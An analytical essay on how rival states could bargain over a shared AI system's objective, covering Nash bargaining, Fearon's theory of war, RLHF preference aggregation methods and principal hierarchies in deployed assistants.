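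Nash's threat model requires parties to carry out their threats even when doing so would hurt them. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) notes that enforcement is a much smaller problem when the parties interact over a long period. In the paper's model, two parties affect each other in every round until they sign a binding contract. There is a small chance that either party is stubborn and follows a fixed strategy regardless of its interests. A rational party can then secure almost exactly the share that Nash's model predicts by imitating a stubborn party, refusing to accept less than that share and taking its threatened action in every round while it waits.

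Their result depends on contracts that nobody can break. Without them, the model allows many different divisions. A shared machine that reliably followed an agreed policy would resemble such a contract, so the theory of threats would be more relevant to the talks over that policy.

In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) examined whether other bargaining rules would discourage arming. In their model, parties can spend on "guns", which improve their position if talks fail but reduce what they can share. They compared several rules, including equal sacrifice, under which both parties give up the same amount of utility relative to their best possible results. When the parties were alike, equal sacrifice left both better off than the other rules did because the threat point influenced the settlement least. They conclude that norms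 against threats can have real benefits, even when rivals' statements of those norms seem rhetorical.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, a later study of the same question, adds trade between the rivals. Nash's rule always led to some arming, but when the gains from trade were large, equal sacrifice or an equal division of the surplus could support peace without arms. When the gains were small, the rivals armed under every rule. Both studies use theoretical models, so they do not show how strongly real governments would respond to a change of rule.

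A and B could discourage preparation by agreeing to calculate the disagreement point as if neither would attack. In the example, this point would stay at (4, 4), each state would get 5, and preparing would only waste 0.5. Both would still accept the result, because 5 is more than either could get by carrying out its threat. The rule would fail if a state could get more by attacking than from the agreement.

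Parties may also dispute what counts as an attack. If A speeds up its own AI programme, it improves its alternative to a deal and may worsen B's. B may well call this a threat, though A will call it ordinary research.

### When the parties favour different rules

Each of these rules is defensible, and rivals may disagree about which one to use. In the computing example, A would prefer to maximise the sum of utilities, which gives it 75%, and B would prefer Echenique and Núñez's rule, which gives A 50%. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this kind of conflict normative disagreement. They studied what happens when principals train separate AI agents to follow different rules and the agents then interact.

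In one simple game, two agents must each choose B or S in every round. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing. The sum of utilities is highest when both choose B, and the lower of the two utilities is highest when both choose S. The product of expected utilities is highest when a fair coin toss decides between these two outcomes, which gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average. If each agent insists on a different reasonable rule, they may fail to coordinate and get nothing.

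The researchers tested two learning methods. The first, LOLA, accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what the other agent learns. The second is a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates according to a given rule and punishes the other agent when it detects a violation. In games with one obvious form of cooperation, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated. In games with several competing forms, cooperation declined somewhat when the agents followed the same rule and sharply when they followed different ones. In a game about collecting coins, some agents punished another agent for following a rule based on fairness because they mistook its behaviour for cheating.

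As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable rules instead of one. An agent that notices the other following a different rule picks again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that doesn't fit any acceptable rule. Cooperation improved considerably, even when only one agent was flexible, and broke down only when the two sets had no rule in common. The researchers also suggest training agents to deliberate about the axioms behind each rule.

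An agent that accepts either of two rules can be exploited, because it will end up following the other agent's preferred rule if the other accepts only that one. Stastny and colleagues found no way around this trade-off between avoiding failure and avoiding exploitation. They also worked with small games in which each agent knew the other's rewards, whereas rival states would not know each other's.

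Principals who build one shared system avoid part of this problem because the system acts as a central planner. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that such a planner can select one of several equally good joint actions, while separate learners may each pick a different one. The principals can still fail to agree on the rule before they build the system.

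The states could toss a coin to choose between their favourite rules, though this would be slightly inefficient. If A and B toss a coin between the equal-weight sum and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A can expect 68.4% of the computing and B a utility of 0.559. Guaranteeing A 68.4% would give B slightly more, 0.562. The larger difficulty is that once the states know how much each rule would give them, choosing a rule is the same dispute as choosing a share. The parties can more easily accept a rule on its merits if they choose it before they know whom it will favour.

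## Which conflicts a shared objective can settle

Rules for dividing the gains from an agreement are useful only if there are gains to divide, and that depends on what the two sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight even though fighting is costly. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to accept it without fighting. He argued that an explanation of war between rational states has to show what kept them from making such a deal.

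### How the cost of fighting makes room for a deal

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Each can therefore expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting and prefers any share above 40 to war. Both states thus prefer any division that gives A between 40 and 60 to fighting.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If A would win with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, the range runs from *p* − c_A to *p* + c_B. If A's chance of winning rose to 80%, the range would move to 70% to 90% of the prize, but its width would not change. Fearon measures the costs relative to the stakes, so they are also large when two states have little to gain from defeating each other.

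The result requires one true probability of victory, states that do not like to gamble, and a prize they can divide as finely as they wish. Conflicting forecasts can hide the range of divisions that both states prefer to war, as in the earlier example where each was 80% sure of winning. Risk aversion widens this range. If each state values a share *s* at 10√*s*, the whole prize is still worth 100, but a share of 16 is worth 40, the same as war. Both states then prefer any division between 16 and 84 to war.

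### When only one side can have the prize

If the prize can't be divided, a peaceful settlement gives one state 100 and a second state nothing, which is less than the 40 the second state could expect from fighting. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War.

He considers this explanation logically sound but weaker than the two he prefers, which are that states have private information they have reason to misrepresent and that they cannot commit to a deal. States can usually add something to the bargain, such as money. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using a lottery to allocate construction contracts.

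In the example, both states prefer a lottery to war if the lottery gives A between a 40% and a 60% chance of the prize. War is a lottery with even odds, and a coin toss offers the same odds without the costs. Risk aversion does not widen this range, because the states face a gamble either way.

A shared AI system could also follow a mixed objective that settles several issues at once. For example, A could get a disputed port while the system spends more of its time on B's research. B must gain more than 40 from the extra research, and A must lose less than 60. If the two states value research equally, the compensation has to fall between 40 and 60, as before. If B gains 70 from the research and A loses only 20, the deal gives A 80 and B 70.

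Fearon thinks the obstacles to such deals usually come from domestic politics. Nobody seems to have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns ruling, since this would have violated too many conventions. Nationalism later made it harder for leaders to trade territory. An AI system could run a complicated exchange or a lottery, but it would not make either acceptable to the public.

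Powell (2006) replied to Fearon that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible, and treated failures to agree in such cases as commitment problems. If two states toss a coin for the prize, the loser gets nothing but can still expect 40 from a war, so it has a reason to fight rather than accept the result.

### Goals that a limited share can satisfy

Now suppose the prize is a stock of 100 units of computing power. A needs 10 units to run its hospitals and power grid and has no use for more, so its utility rises by 10 with each unit until it reaches 100. B's utility rises by 1 with each unit, without limit. War still gives each side a utility of 40, but an agreement can give A the 10 units it needs and B the other 90, for utilities of 100 and 90.

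The two states do not have to agree on exact weights to reach this result. A machine that maximises the weighted sum gives A its 10 units whenever 10 × w_A is greater than w_B, or when A's weight is above 1/11 (about 9%). It gives A no more than 10 units as long as B's weight is above zero. Nash's rule gives the same division.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply this idea on a much larger scale in *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine that most people hold common-sense moral views, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its ideal society and leave every other accessible galaxy to the minority. Each group would get almost everything it wanted, even if one were much smaller than the other.

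A party may not stay satisfied, however. As people become richer, they satisfy their limited wants and spend more on whatever wants remain, which need not be generous. Forethought notes that some people might want ever more galaxies to own, or ever more copies of themselves. It estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return, and treats this as weak evidence that greater wealth will not make people much more altruistic. In the example, B should worry that A will find uses for an eleventh unit.

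### Unlimited goals over the same resources

If both states want as much computing power as possible and value each additional unit as much as the last, an agreement can only divide it, so each state gains only by avoiding the war. As in the paperclip case, a fixed weighted sum would not divide it, because the state with the larger weight would get everything. The states would have to write the split into the policy, much as they would in an ordinary treaty.

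Many goals fall between these two cases, because each additional unit of resources is worth less than the last but never worthless. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of a decisive lead. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1, or they could agree to take 5,000 each. If each state values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, and the deal gives it fifty times that amount.

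If both states valued each additional unit as much as the last, this advantage would disappear, as in the earlier example of bargaining before the leader is known. The gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal. The case for sharing depends heavily on great powers caring less about each additional unit, which the essay assumes but does not demonstrate.

Whether a shared objective can settle a conflict also depends on each side's odds of winning. On the essay's assumptions, both states prefer an even split as long as each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. A state that was 99% sure of winning would accept no less than about 9,120 units.

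Parties with unlimited goals can gain more if one use of the resources serves both. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. Suppose one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom. They could create a society whose members are blissful and wise. If each group considers this society 80% as good as its own ideal, using all the resources for it gives each group 80% of its maximum value, compared with 50% from dividing them equally. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two groups' values selects the shared society at any weight between 0.2 and 0.8.

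Similar values do not guarantee a hybrid good. Two groups that care most about worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two great powers that each want to lead the same industry are in a similar position.

Even parties with unlimited goals can trade if they differ in other ways. One may want nearby resources while the other does not care where they are, or one may be more willing to wait or to take risks.

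### Wanting to be ahead, or wanting the other side to lose

A state with a positional goal cares how it ranks against its rival. It may want to be the stronger power, however strong either one is. If A's utility is its own holdings minus B's, and B's utility is the reverse, the two utilities always add up to zero, so a machine that weights them equally scores every outcome the same.

Positional goals also remove the usual reason to avoid war, because the gap between two states does not change if each loses 10 by fighting. Hostility has the same effect, since a hostile state counts its rival's losses as gains. The table below uses the earlier example, in which the prize is 100, the odds are even and each state loses 10 in a war. Each state's utility is its own holdings minus *m* times its rival's.

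| Value of *m* | Each state expects from war | Smallest share it will accept | Divisions that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: indifferent to the rival | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.5: dislikes the rival's gains | 20 | 46.7 | 46.7 to 53.3 |
| 1: cares only about the gap | 0 | 50 | None; an even split is as good as war |
| 1.5: hates the rival's gains more than it values its own | −20 | 52 | None |

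In the last row, each state needs 52 of the 100 units, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon assumes that the costs of fighting leave each side worse off overall, so his argument does not cover such states.

Hostility also affects what the machine does if the parties reach an agreement. Suppose only B is hostile, and each unit that A gains lowers B's utility by half a unit. In the weighted sum, a unit of benefit to A then counts for w_A − 0.5 × w_B. With equal weights, a benefit to A counts half as much as the same benefit to B. If B has more than two thirds of the total weight, benefits to A lower the weighted sum, so the machine would withhold a medicine from A even if supplying it cost nothing.

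If both states are as hostile as in the last row of the table, a machine that gives them equal weight will destroy the prize and leave both with nothing. Both would prefer this to an even split, so the principle of following unanimous preferences supports this outcome.

The parties could instead agree that the machine will count only the benefits each receives, and ignore what each feels about the other's. This stops the machine from pursuing harm, but hostility can still affect the negotiations. Suppose that B's utility is its own benefit minus half of A's, and that without an agreement A would get 1 and B would get 4. A shared system could give each of them 6. B would receive 2 more than before, but its utility would fall from 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 to 6 − 3 = 3, so it would refuse. If A accepted 4 instead of 6, B's utility would be 6 − 2 = 4 and it would sign. B's hostility would then have reduced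 A's benefit by 2, even though the machine ignored it.

### How much trade between values can achieve

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether trade could bring about a future nearly as good as possible, even if only a minority aims at what is morally best. Their answer depends on which moral view is correct. If resources can produce only a limited amount of value on that view, a small share of them may be enough. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, the minority probably gets little more than its own share can produce, unless other groups happen to want something compatible.

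Threats could undo these gains even where trade works. In Forethought's calculation, using 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats would lower the future's value by only two percentage points if good and bad things count equally. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the same use of resources would make the future worse than nothing.

In their essay summary *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a near-best future. MacAskill still puts the expected value of the future at only about 5–10% of the best achievable, assuming humanity survives and leaving aside the risk of vast suffering.

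A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) objected that, by this analysis, trade will probably miss such a narrow target, and argued for steadily improving society instead. Moorhouse partly defended optimism in the same thread, arguing that some people would be content if their own part of the world went well and the rest avoided what they find repugnant, and that trade might secure this. He thought such views were less tenable than they first appear, but not hopeless.

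The essay's standard is too demanding for rivals, who only need an agreement that is better than what they would get without one. Two states with unlimited wants can reach such an agreement by avoiding the losses of a war, even if each gets only half of what it wanted.

In another respect, the essay is too optimistic to apply directly to rivals, because it assumes that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and negotiation costs tiny. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a review of the series that includes the essay, finds the series' central argument robust but much of its forecasting too speculative. The assumption about contracts matters most to the party with the smaller share. If contracts could be broken, a group that kept only the Milky Way would be at the mercy of whoever held all the other galaxies.

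### Outcomes, rank and security

Disputes between states over medicines, energy, research time or the income from a shared system are mostly about what each state receives. A shared objective can divide these resources, and it works best when the states want different things or need only a limited amount. In a dispute over computing power, however, each state may mainly want the advantage it would gain over the other.

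How far a compromise can settle a contest for rank depends on how much the states value parity. Suppose each state values being dominated at 0 and being dominant at 1, and that in a contest with even odds each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 in lives and money. Each can then expect 0.4 from competing. If both states mainly fear domination, they might value parity at 0.8 and would accept an objective that preserves it. If both mainly want to dominate, they might value parity at 0.2 and would rather compete. A coin toss for dominance would be worth 0.5 to each, but the loser would have to let its rival become dominant.

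States that want only to be safe can still threaten each other, because the steps one takes to protect itself make another less secure. This is the security dilemma. Fearon argues that it does not explain war on its own, since it does not show why the two states could not reach an agreement. Whether both can be safe at once depends partly on the technology. If defence is easier than attack, a shared system could strengthen both states' defences, as in Critch and Russell's example of a joint security system. If the same capability serves both defence and attack, making one state safer endangers the other, and security becomes a positional goal.

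Even purely defensive technology can upset the balance of power. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against nuclear weapons so that both sides would remain vulnerable to retaliation. Forethought's 2026 essay suggests that two powers could similarly agree to grow in proportion, so that neither could gain a decisive lead. A shared AI system could include this balance in its objective and direct its research accordingly. But a secret programme outside the system could still give one state a decisive lead.

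## How language models are trained on conflicting preferences

Once rivals have agreed on an objective, developers build it into today's language models partly by training them on people's judgements, which often conflict. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), treats all the judgements as if they came from one person, so it produces a compromise objective that nobody has negotiated.

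### The three steps of RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good examples of the task. This gives them a reference model, π_ref.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*).
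3. They train the language model to write answers with high scores without moving too far from the reference model.

The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is

e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

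In the third step, the model maximises its average score minus λ times its distance from the reference model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. In the best solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/λ).

The reward model serves as a merged utility function, but the formula has only one *r* and no variable for who made which choice.

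### A majority that cares little

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B:

| Group | Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Minority | 40% | 0 | 1 |

If the two groups' scales are comparable, A has an average utility of 0.36 and B has 0.70. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, however strongly the minority prefers B.

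The third step can enlarge this lead. Suppose the reference model gives both answers equally often. If the developers set λ to 0.1, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time and the minority's preferred answer about 2% of the time. If they set λ to 1, the split is 60% to 40%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most customers slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

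A group's influence in pooled training also depends on how much of the data it supplies. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a model trained on pooled feedback fits an average of the groups' choices, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. They had GPT-4 simulate users from two groups with different tastes and trained a reward model on the pooled choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, when the first group was ten times as large.

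### Pooling as a Borda count

With only two answers, pooled training favors the answer most people prefer, as in an ordinary vote. For more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is an old voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. A 2014 paper had already made this connection, but it didn't consider differences between people that the data doesn't record.

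Suppose the developers add an answer C to the example. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now ranks B first, even though nobody has changed their preference between A and B and C is nobody's favourite. Answer A is still the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each of the other answers head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to select such a winner as a flaw that RLHF shares with Borda voting. In this example, however, ranking B above A raises average utility.

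It also lets whoever chooses the candidate answers influence the result. If the developers add a slightly worse copy of A, which everyone ranks just below A, then A's average rises to 73% and B's falls to 60%. A rival who controls the list could therefore change the result without changing anyone's weight or misreporting any preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers by average utility if the differences between people look like random noise of the same kind for every answer. Rivals seldom disagree in this way. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the right ranking from people's choices between answers alone, because the choices do not show how much each person cares. They warn, however, that a system that favours strong feelings may serve the people with the most extreme views.

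Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. For one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. When the researchers mixed the two sets without marking which was which, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that the data contained a hidden conflict.

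A further test compared safe answers with harmful ones that users had obtained by tricking a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. A second version of the new method, which judged each answer by the low end of its estimated range of scores, did so in 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Judging answers by the low end works somewhat like a veto, because an answer scores badly if either kind of rater would strongly object to it.

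### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, gives each group its own reward model, *r_u* for group *u*. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

min_u E_π[r_u(y)] − λ · KL(π, π_ref).

The first term is the average score of whichever group does worst. At each step of training, the algorithm finds that group and adjusts the language model in its favour. In the 60–40 example, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best policy gives A about 45% of the time and B about 55%, so each group scores 0.545. No other policy gives the worse-off group a higher score, but always giving B would raise the average to 0.70.

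The method starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best explains that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats. It requires no advance information about who belongs to which group. In tests with two simulated groups, it had sorted every user correctly after four rounds.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two wishes were easy to combine. A larger experiment used a model with seven billion parameters and the GPT-4 users. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original model:

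| Training method | Win rate for group 1 | Win rate for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, group 1 six times as large | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, group 1 ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Protecting the second group cost the first nothing here. However, the test used only 50 prompts, and no human judged the answers.

The max-min rule is closely related to a weighted sum. The lowest of several scores equals their lowest possible weighted average, since one could put all the weight on that score. Maximising the minimum therefore means finding the policy that does best under the least favourable weights. *MPO* (2025) uses this connection in a method for mixing models after training.

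The formula for the third step of RLHF shows how such mixing can work. Suppose two states, A and B, train separate models from the same reference model with the same λ. A's model gives answer X 90% of the time and Y 10%, while B's gives X 20% and Y 80%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each answer, taking square roots and rescaling the results to total 100% gives X a probability of 60% and Y 40%. Training one model on the equally weighted average of the two reward functions would give the same result. Unequal weights would replace the square roots with other powers.

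### Choosing the welfare rule openly

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, assume that the developers know which party made each comparison. If V_m(π) is the average reward of party *m* under policy π, and there are *M* parties, the developers can choose among three rules:

- utilitarian: maximise (1/M) Σ V_m(π);
- Nash: maximise (Π V_m(π))^(1/M);
- egalitarian: maximise the smallest V_m(π).

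(A refinement called leximin breaks ties in the egalitarian rule by comparing the next-worst-off parties.)

An example shows why it matters to label which group each preference came from. Half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled data, every answer wins half its comparisons, so the data don't identify B as a compromise. With a separate reward function for each half, the Nash and egalitarian rules both select B. The utilitarian rule ranks all three answers equally because each has an average value of 0.5.

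Each party's rewards are uncertain because the data is limited, so the algorithm considers every set of rewards that reasonably fits the data. It scores each policy under the set that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the best score. Zhong and colleagues prove that with enough suitable data the chosen policy is close to Pareto-optimal, at least among policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt.

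One simulation of the Nash rule had 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible answers to each prompt. Half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. The new method came closer to the best possible Nash score than the alternatives at every reported amount of data. Pooling the comparisons fell well short even with thousands per party, and giving each party equal total weight did not fix this. More data cannot fix it either, because pooling fits a single reward function to three conflicting sets of preferences.

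Comparisons still don't determine the zero point of a party's rewards. If the developers add 1 to all of a party's rewards, the party makes the same choices as before, but the Nash and egalitarian rules may choose a different policy. In the example with A, B and C, suppose B were worth only 0.4 to each half. The product of the rewards would be 0.16 for B and 0 for A or C, so the Nash rule would select B. After adding 1 to every reward, the product is 1.96 for B and 2 for A or C, so the rule would select A or C instead.

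Zhong and colleagues fix the constant in advance, though they acknowledge that it can change the chosen policy. In Nash's bargaining theory, the disagreement point sets the zero, but people's choices between two chatbot answers contain no information about what they could get without the chatbot. Rivals would have to bargain over the zero separately. The framework also takes the list of parties and their weights as given, and assumes that the parties answer honestly.

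### How much benefit comparisons can hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a training method can fall short of the best average utility. They define its distortion as

best achievable average utility / average utility after training,

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what they could have had.

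In this model, people sometimes pick the answer they like less, and they do so more often when they care less about the difference. A number β measures how consistently they pick the answer they prefer. In the 60–40 example with β = 5, the majority picks A only 62% of the time because it cares little about the difference, while the minority picks B 99% of the time. B therefore wins 62% of the comparisons. With β = 50, both groups almost always pick the answer they prefer, and A wins 60%. The winner changes from B to A at a β of about 16. People's mistakes therefore provide information about how much they care, and this information disappears as people become more consistent.

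If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. For β = 5, this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose about 5% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.02. The strong preferences of the few exactly balance the weak preferences of the many, so every answer wins half its comparisons. The special answer has two and a half times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

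Gölz and colleagues then compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback. The second method takes its name from Nash's idea of equilibrium, not from his bargaining solution. It fits no reward model, and instead looks for a lottery over answers that no other permitted lottery beats more than half the time. For large β, the results are roughly:

| Method | No limit on moving away from the reference model | With such a limit |
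|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee possible | β/2 | β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | At least β, at most of the order of β² | Grows exponentially with β, or has no upper bound |

RLHF does badly under the limit because the reward model may fit the wrong comparisons. If most of the data compares answers *a* and *b* with a popular answer *c*, the reward model can fit those comparisons well but still rank *a* and *b* in the wrong order. When the limit rules out *c*, the language model has to choose between *a* and *b*, so this error affects its answer.

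Nash learning offers the best worst-case guarantee on average utility, but it does not specially protect minorities. In the 60–40 example with very consistent people, it always gives A. It still chooses A after C is added, because A beats both B and C, whereas RLHF would switch to B.

A small number of rivals could avoid much of this problem. Gölz and colleagues note that many comparisons from one known person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant, provided the answers vary somewhat at random. Two states could each supply thousands of labelled comparisons. But the model also assumes that everyone has the same β and a utility scale from 0 to 1. If one state's officials answered more consistently than the other's, developers could mistake that consistency for stronger preferences.

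### Giving each group its own answer

The methods described so far give everyone the same policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead lets one model respond differently to different groups, using information about each user. If half the users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second, choosing between them with any fixed probabilities gives an average utility of 0.5, while a model that can identify each user's group can give everyone a utility of 1.

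A user can belong to several groups but gets only one lottery over answers. The algorithm keeps a lottery for each group, combines the lotteries of the user's groups, and updates them after each comparison. It is designed to produce a policy that no single fixed lottery would beat by much within any group. The error for each group depends on how many of its members the training has sampled, so small groups need more data overall.

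Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on human ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the group that did worst, the best fixed lottery would have provided 8% more utility than the new method and 28% more than Nash learning.

Rivals could use this approach when each can have its own result. A shared system could write reports for states A and B in the style each prefers. It could not settle who should hold a disputed port by giving them different answers, because the same outcome applies to both.

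### Ranks and permissions in deployed assistants

After training, assistants also receive instructions from several parties. The companies that build them mostly handle conflicts between these instructions by ranking the parties and giving each one permissions rather than a numerical weight.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the version published in January 2026, lists three kinds of principal, in rough order of how much Claude should trust them: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. An operator can restrict Claude to certain subjects or allow users to change some of its defaults, but cannot give users more permissions than the operator has. But users keep some protections against operators. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere.

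OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in what it calls a chain of command. In the versions from late 2025, no instruction can override the top level of rules. OpenAI's other system-level rules come next, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions, and defaults that developers or users can change. A higher-level instruction generally prevails over a lower-level one, and a later instruction usually replaces an earlier one at the same level.

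Ranking the parties avoids the problem of comparing utilities, since the system does not have to measure how much each party cares. But a ranking is little help when the parties are equals. If A and B were both users, each could override the other by speaking last. If A were the operator and B a user, A would set the limits on what B could request. The protections for users come closer to the guaranteed minimum that a weaker rival would want, one the stronger party cannot remove.

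Anthropic's constitution allows an operator to give users authority over different matters, so that one user might control a project's design and another its resources. Rivals could divide authority in the same way, but they would need to agree on who acts as the operator. Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that current systems may not reliably follow even a clear ranking.

*MPAC* gives each principal a separate agent. The agents announce their plans before acting, and a coordinator reports any overlap. If nobody settles the conflict in time, the protocol blocks further changes to the disputed part of the shared work. In a test with three agents reviewing code, coordination took 3 seconds, compared with 69 seconds when a human handled the agents in turn. The test did not measure whether the principals considered the results fair.

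### From pooled raters to rival parties

These experiments support one part of the case for a shared objective, which is that developers can train a single model to serve several conflicting sets of preferences and can choose the rule that combines them. Most of the evidence comes from small problems, simulated people or the style of short texts, so it supports weaker conclusions about a system that would have to pursue two states' goals over many years.

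In every experiment, a single team also ran the training and chose the prompts, the candidate answers, the reference model and λ. Each of these choices can favour one side. Suppose states A and B agree on equal weights, and their preferred answers have the same weighted score. The third step of RLHF then leaves the relative probabilities of those answers unchanged, so if the reference model gave A's answer nine times as often as B's, the trained model will too. The states would therefore have to negotiate over the reference model as well as the reward function.

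When developers pool people's judgements, a group's influence usually depends on its size or on how much data it supplies. Unlike rival states, these people do not negotiate with each other, and they cannot veto the finished model.

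## When parties misstate what they want

Every method of combining goals relies on what the parties report about themselves, and a party that knows the method can choose its report to its own advantage. A method is incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting honestly. The stricter standard, strategyproofness, requires that honesty be best for each party whatever the others report. Critch lists six problems that a framework for negotiating over a shared machine would still have to solve, and ranks incentive compatibility as the second hardest. He expects parties to exaggerate what they could get without an agreement. They may also misreport their beliefs so that the machine's decisions seem to affect them more than they do.

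### Lies about goals, alternatives and beliefs

Suppose state A wants only vaccines and state B wants only batteries. A shared system can follow a balanced policy, which produces half a unit of each, or a vaccine policy, which produces three quarters of a unit of vaccine and no batteries. The system chooses the policy with the higher total reported utility. The numbers come from an example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) that shows how one party can gain by lying.

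| | Balanced policy | Vaccine policy |
|---|---|---|
| A's true utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B's true utility | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| A's false report | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if A lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A claims that a unit of batteries harms it as much as a unit of vaccine helps it. The system switches to the vaccine policy, and A's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the agreement let the states report only benefits, A could instead claim that each unit of vaccine is worth 3 to it. The totals would then be 2 and 2.25, and the system would again choose the vaccine policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a party can also manipulate a rule that maximises the lowest utility.

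A lie about alternatives works differently. In the earlier example of threats, a shared system was worth 10 and each state could get 4 alone, so Nash's rule gave each of them 5. If A claims it could get 5 alone and B believes it, A gets 5.5 and B gets 4.5. But if both states claim they could get 5.5 alone, their claims add up to 11, so no agreement seems possible and each ends up with 4.

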